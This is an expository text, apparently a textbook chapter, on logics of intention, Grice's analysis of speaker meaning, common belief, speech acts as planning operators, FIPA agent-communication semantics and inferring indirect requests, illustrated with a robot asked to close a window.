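Cohen and Levesque's theory can guarantee that a persistent goal will come true even if nobody acts on it. They assume that no agent pursues a goal forever. Suppose R has a persistent goal that H's lost umbrella turn up, and the goal doesn't depend on any further reason. Suppose also that R never comes to believe that this is impossible, and is never mistaken when it believes that the umbrella has turned up. R must eventually drop the goal, and can do so only once it believes that the umbrella has turned up. Since that belief must be correct, the theory guarantees that the umbrella will turn up, even if nobody looks for it.

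Creel and colleagues also assume that agents don't put things off forever. A committed agent that never comes to think its goal impossible must at some point believe it is carrying out an action that will achieve the goal. Whether it succeeds depends on whether that belief is correct.

Singh also noticed that, in this logic, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Suppose R pushes the window and it moves halfway. To intend another push, R must believe that R hasn't just pushed the window, but R has. Creel and colleagues solve this by making every intended action include an expected outcome. R intends the first push to get the window moving and the second to shut it. Similarly, a lumberjack intends each chop to make a deeper cut than the last.

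The third problem comes from the requirement that R believe it is about to perform the action. Suppose H asks R to close the window and bring her a blanket. R starts across the room before deciding which to do first, so it doesn't believe it is about to carry out either sequence from start to finish. Whichever it completes won't count as intended. Creel and colleagues distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment to act with a certain result, from a strong one, which adds the belief that one's current action will bring about that result. R can have two weak intentions and make them strong one at a time.

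The drawback of this repair is that an agent must be sure of success to have a strong intention. If R pushes a stiff window without being sure that it will move, R has only a weak intention to close it. Singh holds, more plausibly, that an agent can intend something without believing that it will succeed. Creel and colleagues also concede that their theory does not fully solve the side-effect problem.

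Another question is how long an agent should persist. If R has pushed the window forty times but still believes that it can close and that H wants it closed, Cohen and Levesque's definition requires R to keep trying. Singh doubts that any purely qualitative rule can determine when to stop, since that depends on costs and benefits.

Rao and Georgeff leave the choice to the designer by stating persistence in separate axioms rather than in the definition of intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it no longer believes that success is possible, and an open-minded agent gives up if it no longer has the goal. When H says "Actually, leave it open", only an open-minded robot can stop. Even then, something else must make it drop the goal, because these axioms don't represent that R was acting for H's sake.

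### H's intentions as R sees them

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent that intends something believes that it has that intention. R has no such direct access to H's intentions, and it may also know things about their consequences that she doesn't.

Suppose the cat is on the window ledge. H, who thinks the cat is asleep upstairs, says "Close the window." R believes that H intends the window to be closed, and knows that closing it will shut the cat out. But R need not believe that H intends to shut the cat out. In symbols, B_R I_H closed and B_R (if closed then cat-out) can both be true while B_R I_H cat-out is false.

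H's ignorance of the cat is enough to block the inference, because even in Cohen and Levesque's logic, her goals extend only to what she believes will follow from them. To draw it, R would also need to believe that H knows about the cat. If she did know, R would face the side-effect problem again, because she might be willing to leave the cat outside for a minute without intending to. If R used Cohen and Levesque's definition and expected her to keep believing that the cat would be shut out, it would wrongly conclude that she intended this.

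The same distinction matters when R carries out an instruction by means that H did not foresee. Suppose the latch is broken, and R can keep the window shut only by wedging it with a book from H's shelf. R intends to use the book, but H, who doesn't know the latch is broken, does not. If R attributed this intention to her, it might leave the book there after someone repaired the latch, or tell H that it was only doing what she wanted.

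R should instead record that it intends to use the book because it intends to close the window, and that it intends to close the window because H wants it closed. If H objects to the book, R can look for another wedge without concluding that she no longer wants the window closed.

Sometimes R should make the inference. If H and R both know that a plant on the sill is in the way, H's request to close the window surely covers moving the plant. As Singh notes, it is rational to intend whatever one believes is a necessary means to what one intends. But "if the window is closed, the plant has been moved" has the same logical form as "if the window is closed, the cat is shut out", so R can't tell from the implications alone which of the two H intends. R also needs to know that moving the plant is needed to close the window, while shutting the cat out is a result of closing it. For that, R needs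 a description of what each action requires and what it brings about.

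## When a speaker means something

Speaking is an action too, and H hopes it will change R's mind. When she says "The window leaks", she intends R to believe that it leaks. But people often change each other's minds without telling each other anything, so this intention alone is not enough for her to mean something.

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) tried to work out what else is needed for a speaker to mean something. He set aside sentences like "Those spots mean measles", which can't be true unless the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is wrong, because the conductor means something by ringing the bell.

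### Grice's three clauses

Suppose a murderer leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene so that the detective will suspect its owner. The murderer intends the detective to believe something, but hasn't meant anything by the handkerchief. Grice therefore also required the speaker to intend the audience to recognise that intention, which the murderer wants to hide.

Intending someone to believe something, and to recognise that intention, is still not enough for meaning it. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to recognise that he does, but he hasn't told her so. The head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions. Grice also compares showing Mr X a photograph of Mrs X with another man and drawing him a picture of the same scene. Mr X would be suspicious even if he came across the photograph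 by accident, but the drawing will persuade him only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. Grice counts only the drawing as a case of meaning, because recognising the intention helps to persuade Mr X only in that case.

The same contrast applies to instructions. A policeman who stops a car by standing in its way has not told the driver to stop, but one who waves the driver down has. In the table, "done" stands for "R has closed the window".

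| Clause | H states that p | H tells R to close the window |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | I_H B_R p | I_H done |
| Recognition | I_H B_R I_H B_R p | I_H B_R I_H done |
| Reason | H intends R to believe p partly because R recognises that she intends it to | H intends R to act partly because R recognises that she intends it to |

Putting B_R in front of the recognition clause for instructions gives B_R I_H B_R I_H done. This is the long formula that distinguished a request from a wish, except that it now specifies that R closes the window.

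The reason clause has no translation, because B and I cannot express "because". The nearest attempt is I_H (if B_R I_H B_R p, then B_R p), but Herod also satisfies the corresponding formula. In every future Herod has chosen, Salome believes that John is dead, so the conditional is true whatever she believes about his intention. Cohen and Levesque's definition offers a partial remedy for instructions. It allows an intention to depend on a reason, so H can intend R to have an intention to close the window that depends on H wanting it closed. Their logic has no similar way to make a belief depend on a reason.

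The hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention must also be a reason for the response, not merely its cause. Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a particular grunt as a signal to blush. Grice denies that the grunt means anything, because the man can't control his blushing. A robot that runs its closing routine whenever it detects the words "Close the window" is in much the same position, and an owner who knows how it works is operating it as she would a light switch.

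What a speaker means doesn't include the later effects of what she says. If H tells R that it is fourteen degrees and relies on that fact alone to get R to close the window, she means only that it is fourteen degrees.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) recounts how later counterexamples led Grice to change the intended effects. A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 can't be trying to make the examiner believe it, since the examiner already does. From 1968, Grice therefore held that someone who states p intends the audience to think that the speaker believes p, or I_H B_R B_H p. This suits R, which may already know from its own thermometer that the room is cold when H says so. For instructions, the intended effect became the audience's intention to act, or I_H I_R done. If R intends to open the window as instructed but finds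 it stuck, R has still responded as H meant it to.

The reason clause has met stronger objections. When someone has forgotten an acquaintance's name and a friend says "Rose", the friend surely means that the acquaintance's name is Rose, but expects the word itself to jog the person's memory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, several philosophers broadly on Grice's side, including Stephen Schiffer, have suggested dropping or weakening the clause. Intuitions about the photograph aren't firm either.

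### The missing intention

A speaker can satisfy all three clauses without telling anyone anything. Strawson (1964) showed this in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* with an example in which someone arranges evidence for another person to see.

H wants R to believe that the window leaks, so she pours some water on the sill. She knows that R is watching from the hall, but R doesn't know that she knows. R sees her pour the water, so it won't take the puddle as evidence of a leak. It will conclude that she wants it to believe the window leaks. Since R trusts her not to want it to believe anything false, it will also conclude that the window does leak. H foresees and intends all of this.

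Let m1 be I_H B_R leaks, and form each further m by putting I_H B_R in front of the previous one, so that m2 is I_H B_R m1 and m3 is I_H B_R m2. H has m1, the effect clause, and m2, the recognition clause. She also intends R's recognition of m1 to be its reason for believing that the window leaks. But R doesn't know that she has m2, and thinks she is relying on the puddle. She hasn't told R that the window leaks, and if R later accused her of having said so, she could truthfully deny it.

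The missing intention is m3, or I_H B_R I_H B_R I_H B_R leaks in full. Strawson added it as a condition on communicating but did not claim that no more were needed. He also pointed out that Grice had not explained what it is to understand a speaker, and suggested that the hearer must take the speaker to have all of these intentions. R must therefore believe m3, and the formula for that belief, B_R m3, has depth seven.

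People do have motives for such schemes. In an example by Dennis Stampe, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, an employee is playing bridge against his boss and wants the boss to win. An open signal would offend the boss, so when the employee has a good hand, he smiles in a way that is almost, but not quite, like a spontaneous smile. He intends the boss to notice the difference, realise that the employee wants him to know about the good hand, and be touched.

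Schiffer showed in 1972 that adding Strawson's condition only moves the problem up a level. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Alice is at the piano when Bob walks in, and she sings "Moon Over Miami" in a raucous voice. She wants Bob to think that she is relying on the noise to drive him out, but also to see through this and leave because he isn't wanted. Some days later she sings "Tipperary", after getting a friend to warn Bob about her methods. Bob now knows that she wants him to leave because he isn't wanted, but he thinks she is trying to hide this, when in fact she arranged for him to know it.

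The same trick works with the puddle. Before pouring the water, H gets a neighbour to tell R, "She knows you watch her, and she'll expect you to see through it." R now believes m2, as H intends, so H has m3. But R thinks H is hiding m2 and doesn't suspect that the tip came from her.

| Case | What the audience recognises | What the schemer conceals |
|---|---|---|
| The planted handkerchief | None of the intentions | m1 |
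| The puddle | m1 | m2 |
| The puddle, with the neighbour's tip | m1 and m2 | m3 |

Requiring m4 would rule out the neighbour's case, but not a more elaborate plot in which someone conceals m4. However many intentions the definition lists, someone can have them all while hiding the last one.

### Ways to stop the regress

Grice considered declaring that nobody can have intentions nested beyond some depth. People do have such limits, but as he and Schiffer both recognised, it is hard to say where they fall. A limit on human brains also seems a poor explanation of what communication is.

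He preferred to ban hidden intentions altogether. In the notation above, H must not have any m that H intends R not to recognise. This one condition replaces the whole list. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish wondered why a definition should forbid this kind of deception when it allows lying, and Schiffer doubted that the ban would rule out his most intricate cases. The ban still has a practical advantage for a robot, because R can presume that H has no hidden intention until something looks staged, even though R can't prove it.

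Schiffer's own solution was to require what he called mutual knowledge. Roughly, the speaker must intend to make it mutually known that she is trying to affect the audience by getting it to recognise her intention. Two people facing each other across a table with a candle on it both know that the candle is there, both know that they both know, and so on. The puddle case fails this test. R believes m1, and H believes that R does, but R doesn't believe that H believes this, so B_R B_H B_R m1 is false. Some philosophers still follow Schiffer. For example, Warner (2025), in *Gricean Theories of Reference*, adds a common-knowledge condition to the definition of speaker meaning.

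Grice objected that this swaps one regress for another. Schiffer answered that the regress is harmless because it arises even in one person's knowledge. Anyone who knows that Berlin is in Germany knows that she knows it, and so on. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Axiom 4 gives a believer beliefs only about her own beliefs. No axiom lets us infer B_H B_R p from B_R p, so whatever makes two people's beliefs match at every level has to come from their situation.

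### Storing an endless belief

The belief version of Schiffer's condition is common belief. Let E p mean that both H and R believe p, that is, B_H p and B_R p. Common belief, written C p, is then an infinite conjunction:

C p = E p and E E p and E E E p, and so on.

No program can store that formula, but it can store a finite equivalence:

C p if and only if E (p and C p).

C p appears on both sides, so logicians call this a fixed-point definition. The right-hand side implies both E p and E C p. Since C p implies E p, E C p implies E E p, and repeating the step gives every later level.

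The equivalence alone doesn't define C p, because an impossible statement also satisfies it. If "the window is both open and closed" replaces C p, the left-hand side is false, and so is the right-hand side, because under axiom D nobody can believe an impossibility. The full definition therefore adds that C p is the weakest statement for which the equivalence holds. This gives the rule that if a statement s implies E (p and s), then s implies C p.

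Suppose s is "H has just said 'Close the window' to R, face to face, and both are paying attention." If s is true, both believe s, which is written E s. R can store s and this rule, then derive whatever nested beliefs it needs. For example, R gets B_H B_R B_H s by applying the rule three times. H and R must both take the rule for granted, but the memory needed doesn't grow with the depth of nesting. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, calls a definition of this kind "shared environment" and dismisses the worry that infinitely many beliefs won't fit into a finite mind. Lederman gives the example of believing, for every number above zero, that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly that many times.

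In a possible-worlds model, C p is true at a world if p is true at every world reachable from it by any chain of H's and R's arrows. A program can check this by visiting each world once. In the four-world model where R has closed the window and H thinks it is open, the arrows lead from the actual world to all four worlds. The window is open in two of them and closed in two, so neither "open" nor "closed" is common belief. But B_H open is true in all four, so H and R commonly believe that H believes the window is open, although it is closed and R believes that it is closed.

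The infinite conjunction and the fixed point are equivalent in models like this one. In *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988), Barwise argued that they are not equivalent in general, and that the fixed point is the better analysis of what people mean by common knowledge.

The same construction works on intentions directly. Instead of listing m1, m2 and m3, we can define a single intention m that refers to itself:

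m if and only if I_H B_R (leaks and m).

H intends R to believe that the window leaks and to recognise this very intention. Unfolding m yields m1, m2, m3 and so on, so neither the puddle case nor the neighbour's tip satisfies m. Grice summarised his analysis as inducing a belief "by means of the recognition of this intention", which refers to itself in the same way, and he remarked that it only seems paradoxical. We must again take the weakest solution, and the formula still lacks "because". The unfolding also assumes that H intends the consequences of what she intends, which is harmless here but caused the earlier trouble with side effects.

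### Does anyone ever have common belief?

Two generals, North and South, are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If they attack together they will win, but a general who attacks alone will be badly defeated. They can communicate only through a messenger who has to cross the enemy's camp and may not get through. North sends word that he will attack at dawn. If the message arrives, South believes it, but North doesn't know that it arrived. South can send a confirmation, but won't know whether it arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of belief, but no number of messages is enough to produce common belief.

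Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that under any correct procedure, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. With a messenger who may fail, they therefore never attack. For the corresponding result about common belief, let a stand for "both generals attack". Suppose a general attacks only if he believes the other will, and a general who attacks believes that he is attacking. Then a implies E a. If the generals commonly believe that both meet these conditions, a implies C a by the rule for common belief.

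But holding back after seventeen messages would be absurd, and in experiments with similar problems many people act after only a few. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, therefore rejects the assumption that the generals commonly believe each other to be rational. For any finite number of levels of belief in each other's rationality, there is a model in which the generals have that many levels, are both rational, and attack without common belief. So H and R could coordinate over an unreliable phone line, and their success would not show that they had common belief.

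*Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) argues that people lack common belief even in face-to-face conversation. Suppose Roman and Columba, two perfect reasoners, are looking at a sailboat whose mast is 300 cm tall. Things never look exactly the same to two people, so if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. He knows that if it does, then for all she knows it looks 298 cm tall to him. If both of them take these facts about eyesight for granted, the chain continues down to 100 cm. So they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though it obviously is. Lederman sketches a similar argument for belief.

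At a centimetre per step, the chain takes about two hundred levels to get there, far more than R will ever need. The result matters more for Schiffer's definition. If H means something only when her intention is common knowledge, nobody has ever meant anything. If she need only intend to make it common knowledge, she can mean something, but she never quite achieves what she intends. The sailboat case also depends on a quantity that varies continuously. Whether H said "window" is more like whether the object on the stage is a boat, and the argument is weaker for questions of that kind. Lederman offers a variant that would cover everything, but the sailboat case alone doesn't show that H's words can't be common knowledge.

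Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge but deny that openness requires it. They go back to David Lewis, who analysed it in terms of reasons to believe. Something is common knowledge in Lewis's sense if the situation meets these conditions:

- It gives everyone reason to believe that the situation holds.
- It gives everyone reason to believe that the others have that reason.
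- It gives everyone reason to believe the fact in question.
- Everyone shares the same standards of reasoning.

Roman can't rule out that the mast looks 299 cm tall to Columba, but he has no reason to believe that it does. Linking many such possibilities together doesn't give either of them a reason to believe any of them. So they can have reasons at every level to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though they don't have knowledge at every level. R's stored scene, s, fits this account well because it gives R a reason to expect that H heard herself speak and that H expects R to have heard her, without making R certain of either.

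### Children and other simple speakers

A definition that requires m3 seems to demand far too much of a two-year-old who holds up her cup and says "more". Children ask for things long before they can pass false-belief tests. If they can communicate without intentions about other people's beliefs about their intentions, then communication doesn't consist in having such intentions.

The tests are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they measure whether a child can attribute a false belief, and I_H B_R I_H done involves no false belief. A three-year-old who wrongly predicts where Sally will look for her marble might still intend her father to realise that she wants more milk. To intend that, she would need the concepts of belief and intention, and nobody has shown that every child who says "more" has both.

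Richard Moore (2017) keeps much of Grice's analysis but makes it less demanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore removes the reason clause from the speaker's intentions and treats it as a fact about how communication works. The father responds partly because he recognises that his daughter is addressing him, but she doesn't have to intend that to be his reason. She only has to address him properly, which she can do by looking at him and holding up the cup.

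Ruth Millikan goes further and explains communication by the functions that expressions serve rather than by speakers' intentions. On such a view, people keep saying "Close the window" because it tends to get windows closed, and neither speaker nor hearer has to think about the other's mind. This account is plausible for stock phrases but has more trouble with gestures that have no settled use. In an example by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, someone asks a woman how she is feeling, and she answers by taking a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. Aspirin bottles don't have the function of answering that question, so the questioner has to work out why she is showing the bottle.

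The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the Gricean definition as one for mature language users, which children approximate at first and later satisfy. This defense is consistent, but it implies that a toddler who says "more" doesn't mean anything by it in Grice's sense, so another theory has to explain how toddlers communicate.

Grice was making a claim about what meaning consists in. H means that the window leaks, and not that the door does, because of what she intends. How R finds out what she intends is a separate matter, and the ordinary meaning of her sentence will usually be enough. Adults don't seem to go through long inferences about each other's minds in ordinary conversation, and Grice didn't claim that they do. He expressly denied "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Measurements of how quickly people understand each other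 therefore can't refute his analysis, but a child or adult who meant something without having the intentions it requires would.

The distinction lets R put off deriving nested formulas until it needs them. When H looks at R and says "Close the window", R can record just the request and the scene in which she made it. It needs to reason further only if something is out of place, such as water on the sill on a dry day. If H later asks why it closed the window, R can derive the belief that she intended it to recognise what she wanted, and give that as its reason.

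## Speech acts as planned actions

A planning program stores a description of each action it can use, called an operator. An operator has up to three parts. For R closing the window, they might be:

- **Preconditions**, which must hold before the action: R is at the window, and nothing is in the way.
- **Effects**, which hold afterwards: the window is closed.
- **A body**, which gives the means: push the frame, then turn the latch.

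The program assumes that an action changes only what its effects list. To make a plan, it works backwards from a goal. It finds an operator with the right effect, turns any unmet preconditions into new goals, and repeats this until every precondition is met. Cohen and Perrault add a precondition to every operator that the agent must want to do the action. If H's plan includes an action that R must do but doesn't yet want to, H has a reason to say something that will make R want to do it.

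The philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people perform actions such as promising and warning by speaking, and John Searle listed the conditions for performing them properly. Cohen and Perrault turned two of these speech acts, informing and requesting, into planning operators.

### Informing and requesting

H can't change R's beliefs or intentions directly. Her speech acts therefore change only what R thinks about her, and a separate step leads from there to what R believes or intends. In the table, I_H a means that H intends action a to be done, and can(R, a) means that the preconditions for R to do a are met.

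| Operator | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM(H, R, p) | B_H p | B_R B_H p |
| CONVINCE(H, R, p) | B_R B_H p | B_R p |
| REQUEST(H, R, a) | B_H can(R, a) and B_H B_R can(R, a) | B_R B_H I_H a |
| CAUSE-TO-WANT(H, R, a) | B_R B_H I_H a | B_R I_R a |

If H says that the window leaks, she has informed R even if R doesn't believe her. If she asks R to close it, she has made a request even if R refuses.

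The steps in between are crude. CONVINCE implies that R will believe anything it thinks H believes, and Cohen and Perrault concede that real persuasion usually takes reasons. CONVINCE also allows H to end up believing her own lie. Suppose H lies by telling R that the shop is shut, and R says that it believes her. H now believes that R believes the shop is shut, which is all R needs to convince H that it is shut.

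Some of Searle's conditions follow from planning and need not appear in the definitions. One is that a request is pointless if the hearer is obviously going to act anyway. A planner meets this condition because it adds a REQUEST only if the hearer doesn't already want to act. Another is that a sincere speaker wants the action done, which is why the planner chose a request.

H could also say "I want you to close the window", which is an INFORM about her own intention. It has the same effect as a REQUEST, B_R B_H I_H a, but only the REQUEST requires H to consider whether R thinks it can close the window. Cohen and Perrault see no reason for this difference, so they move the condition to CAUSE-TO-WANT, in the form B_R can(R, a). The two acts still differ, because H can later say "I only told you what I wanted", but "I only requested it" would be an odd excuse. To capture this, Cohen and Perrault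 suggest giving a speech act a body, which is a plan the hearer is meant to recognise. Perrault and Allen developed this idea to explain indirect requests.

### Requests to inform

Since speech acts are actions, a speaker should be able to request one. Cohen and Perrault use this as a test of any set of speech act definitions. A question is a request to inform, so a planner with good definitions of REQUEST and INFORM should be able to plan questions.

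The definitions above fail when H wants to ask which gate her train leaves from. To request an INFORM, she has to specify what R should tell her, such as "The train leaves from gate 8," but she can't because she doesn't know the gate.

The repair is to add two operators that don't specify the answer:

| Operator | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| INFORMREF(R, H, gate) | There is an x such that B_R gate(x) | There is an x such that B_H B_R gate(x) |
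| INFORMIF(R, H, p) | B_R p or B_R not-p | B_H B_R p or B_H B_R not-p |

A speaker uses INFORMREF to answer questions such as "Which gate?" and INFORMIF to answer yes-or-no questions. Their preconditions are the definitions of knowing what and knowing whether, respectively. The corresponding versions of CONVINCE are CONVINCEREF and CONVINCEIF.

Suppose H is at the station with R and believes that R knows what the gate is. H wants to get to the gate but can't plan her walk without knowing where it is, so finding out becomes a goal. She then builds her plan backwards as follows, where "tell" stands for INFORMREF(R, H, gate).

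| Step | What H wants to bring about | Operator | What the operator requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is an x such that B_H gate(x) | CONVINCEREF, by R | There is an x such that B_H B_R gate(x) |
| 2 | There is an x such that B_H B_R gate(x) | INFORMREF, by R | R knows what the gate is, and B_R I_R tell |
| 3 | B_R I_R tell | CAUSE-TO-WANT, by H | B_R B_H I_H tell, and B_R can(R, tell) |
| 4 | B_R B_H I_H tell | REQUEST, by H | can(R, tell) |

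H must now check the requirements that no later step satisfies. R can tell her the gate if it knows what the gate is, and H already believes that it does. R must also believe that it can tell her. This follows from axiom 4, because if R has a number in mind, it believes that it has one. H must also want to make the request, which she does because it is part of her plan. These requirements are all met, so she asks, "Which gate does it leave from?"

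When H carries out the plan, the steps run in the opposite order. Her question makes R believe that she wants to be told, and R then intends to tell her. When R says "Gate 8", she first believes that R thinks it is gate 8, and then believes it herself. Her plan does not contain the number 8. If she had expected R to announce the gate anyway, the goal in step 3 would already have been met and she would not have asked.

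### Requests to request

The definition so far has another fault, which appears in a request to make a request, such as "Ask Tom to open the door." Suppose that Tom is in the hall and H can speak only to R. Under the definition, R can ask Tom only if R believes that Tom can open the door, or B_R can(Tom, open). H can ask R only if she believes that R can do what she is asking, so she needs B_H B_R can(Tom, open) before she speaks. But people often send messages through someone without knowing whether that person thinks the recipient can do what is asked.

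The fault comes from a guideline that Cohen and Perrault had been following. They had written preconditions from the speaker's point of view, beginning with "the speaker believes", and effects from the hearer's. They replace it with a new point-of-view principle, on which no effect, and no precondition about what an agent can do, may begin with "the speaker believes". The precondition that the speaker wants to speak is exempt. The new definitions are:

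| Operator | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM(H, R, p) | p | B_R B_H p |
| REQUEST(H, R, a) | can(R, a) | B_R B_H I_H a |

Under the new definition of INFORM, H must still believe p to plan her own INFORM, because a planner checks preconditions against its own beliefs. The old and new definitions differ only when H plans for someone else to speak. For example, she can now plan to have a child tell R that the key is in the cupboard without first believing that the child thinks so. INFORMREF and INFORMIF are unchanged, because a messenger can't tell anyone which gate it is without knowing.

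R must still believe that Tom can open the door, because CAUSE-TO-WANT requires R to think that it can do what H asks. R can get this belief from H's request. When R recognises the request, it can infer that H thinks the preconditions are met, which gives B_R B_H can(Tom, open), and by CONVINCE R then believes it too. Tom acquires the belief in the same way when R passes the request on, and this would work with any number of go-betweens. Cohen and Perrault call such a belief a side effect of the request. Cohen's planning program could construct most of their examples, but it could not easily find this plan because it ignored the intermediate states that each request would create.

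### Does R have to recognise a request?

So far, R responds to H by first identifying her speech act. Cohen and Levesque, in *Speech Acts and Rationality*, argue that R can skip this, because everything that follows from a request already follows from general principles about rational agents. Their derivation starts from the effect of uttering an imperative. In outline, with G for goals and "done" for "R has closed the window" as before, it goes as follows:

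1. H says "Close the window", and both know that R is listening. R now believes it to be common belief that G_H B_R G_H I_R done. In words, H wants R to believe that she wants R to intend to close the window.
2. R believes it to be common belief that H is sincere. So R believes it to be common belief that G_H I_R done.
3. Agents are always competent to perform their own actions, and closing the window will not be impossible forever. So R believes it to be common belief that H has the goal that R eventually close the window.
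4. R is helpful and has no objection, so it forms the intention.
5. R eventually closes the window.

REQUEST is just a name for the reasoning from step 1 to step 3, as a mathematician might name a lemma. The rest could be named COMPLY. Different languages, and even different agents, may divide the same chain of reasoning differently. Naming parts of the chain can still save time. If R has stored the fact that "Can you...?" usually leads to a certain conclusion, R can try that conclusion first and reason from scratch only if the conditions for it don't hold.

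The formula in step 1 is long because it allows for remarks that aren't serious. Suppose H says "Go jump in the lake" to R when both know that the lake is freezing. They both know that she doesn't want R to jump in, so the sincerity condition fails at step 2, and R can't derive a request even though the sentence is an imperative.

The derivation depends on a generous definition of helpfulness. A helpful agent adopts any goal it believes another agent has for it, unless it has the goal of not doing that action. Step 4 therefore needs only R's belief about what H wants, and R would do the same if it had overheard her wishing the window were closed. The common belief in step 3 matters if R refuses, because R then owes H an answer. R has to keep track of that belief, but it can do so without labeling what H said a "request".

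### A standard for messages between programs

Software agents can avoid much of this inference by labelling their messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, published a standard set of labels with formal definitions. The standard draws heavily on ARCOL, the message language submitted in *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*. FIPA (2002) gives each type of message "feasibility preconditions" and a "rational effect", the reason for sending it. Suppose R sends messages to K, a program that controls the boiler.

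| Message | Feasibility preconditions | Rational effect |
|---|---|---|
| inform(R, K, p) | B_R p, and R does not believe that K already has a view on p | B_K p |
| request(R, K, a) | R believes that K is the one who would do a, R does not believe that K already intends to, and R has any attitudes that a itself requires of R | a is done |

In FIPA, the rational effect of "inform" is that K believes p, whereas the effect of Cohen and Perrault's INFORM is only that K believes R believes p. FIPA doesn't guarantee that an act has its rational effect, because K may distrust R or be too busy to do what R asks.

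A separate rule defines what K can conclude from a message. In the rule's precise form, the receiver believes that the sender intends the receiver to recognise the sender's intention to achieve the rational effect. For a request to turn on the boiler, this gives B_K I_R B_K I_R on. The same formula distinguished H's request from a mere wish in the window story, but here K gets it from the label alone. K may also assume that the preconditions held, so if R informs K that the room is cold, K can conclude that R believes it.

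FIPA handles questions a little differently from Cohen and Perrault. It treats "tell me the gate" as a choice, possibly infinite, among "inform me that it is gate 1", "inform me that it is gate 2" and so on. An agent can plan or request such a choice but can't perform it, so the other agent replies with an ordinary "inform".

### Can anyone check?

Suppose an online shop's agent informs R that H's blanket has been dispatched when it hasn't. The agent has broken the standard only if it didn't believe what it said. R can't see the agent's beliefs, and the shop can always say there was a mix-up. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objects that definitions based on beliefs and intentions don't suit most systems in which independently designed agents interact, because there is no uniform way to determine what such agents believe or intend.

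Reading the agent's code might not settle the matter either. FIPA allows goals and intentions to be implicit in the "programming assumptions" of a simple program, which need not contain anything labelled as a belief. The standard states that testing whether an agent conforms "is not a problem which has been solved". It also gives two versions of one precondition for requests. The main entry requires that R not believe that K already intends to act, while the annex requires that R believe that K does not have the action as a persistent goal. If R has no belief about what K is planning, it may send the request under the first version but not under the second.

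Singh instead defines messages by the public commitments they create. If the shop's agent offers the blanket at £20 until Friday, it is committed to selling at that price to anyone who accepts in time. Whether the agent intended to sell is irrelevant. If R accepts on Thursday and the agent demands £25, an observer can tell from the messages alone that it broke its commitment. Each community of agents can publish its own rules about who owes what to whom, and programmers can build their agents however they like.

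Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, concludes that checking compliance is impossible if definitions refer to mental states. He also complains that an agent using FIPA's "inform" must believe that the receiver doesn't already know the content. That slightly overstates the rule, since it is enough for the sender not to believe that the receiver knows. But the rule does prevent an agent from repeating an agreed price to confirm a deal, which would be sensible.

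The objection is convincing for a standard that strangers must follow, but less so for an agent that uses beliefs and intentions to decide what to say. Magnusson and Doherty, in *Planning Speech Acts in a Logic of Action and Change*, describe FIPA's definitions as only a guide for programmers, and have robots plan speech acts themselves. In their example, a flying robot has to deliver a crate to a storage building that it isn't allowed to enter. A ground robot can enter the building but can't reach the crate. The flying robot plans to take the crate to a helipad that both can reach, and to request that the ground robot take it from there. To plan this, it has to reason about what the ground robot knows and how a request will affect that robot's commitments. It couldn't work out whom to ask, or for what, from a list of public commitments, though an observer could use the list to check afterwards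 whether each robot had kept its word.

Commitments do fill a gap in the mentalist account, however. Cohen and Perrault deliberately leave out obligations, so their operators can't express that R owes H an answer after she asks it to close the window. R could use beliefs and intentions to work out what H means, and commitments to record what they then owe each other.

R also can't ask H to speak in labelled messages. In *Communications*, an earlier chapter on the meaning of messages, Singh sets indirect speech acts aside because programs can use an artificial language without such ambiguities, but he makes an exception for programs that talk to people. H's "It's cold in here" has the form of an "inform", but R has to work out whether it was also a request before anyone can say what it commits R to.

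## Inferring an indirect request

R can work out whether H's remark was also a request by reasoning backward from the remark to the goal H planned to achieve with it. Researchers call this plan recognition, and Perrault and Allen use it to explain how people make requests with statements and questions.

They first separate the form of H's sentence from what she is doing by saying it. An imperative is a "surface request", a statement is a "surface inform", and a question is a surface request to inform. R can tell these apart by grammar alone. Each has a single effect:

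- If H makes a surface request for an action, then B_R I_H action.
- If H makes a surface statement that p, then B_R I_H B_R p.

The method takes a surface act as input and outputs the speech act H intended, such as a REQUEST or an INFORM. A REQUEST works through its body, B_R I_H action, which means that R believes H intends the action. A surface request produces this belief directly, so it is the standard way to make a request, but H can also bring R to the same belief through more steps.

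### Rules for working backwards

R follows that route with a handful of rules.

| Rule | If R believes that H intends... | R may conclude that H intends... |
|---|---|---|
| Action to effect | an action | its effect |
| Precondition to action | a precondition of an action | the action |
| Body to action | the body of an action | the action |
| Wanting to doing | someone to want to do an action | that person to do it |
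| Knowing whether to wanting it so | to know whether p is true | p to be true |

The last rule has a twin that concludes not-p, since someone who asks whether it is raining may be hoping for rain or dreading it. None of the rules is logically valid. They only propose conclusions, which R then has to rate. The whole procedure is roughly this:

1. Identify the surface act.
2. Apply the rules to the most plausible partial plan so far.
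3. Rate the results. If several conclusions exclude one another, divide the rating among them.
4. Work forwards from any goals R already expects H to have, and try to join the two chains.
5. Repeat until a chain arrives at a plausible speech act.

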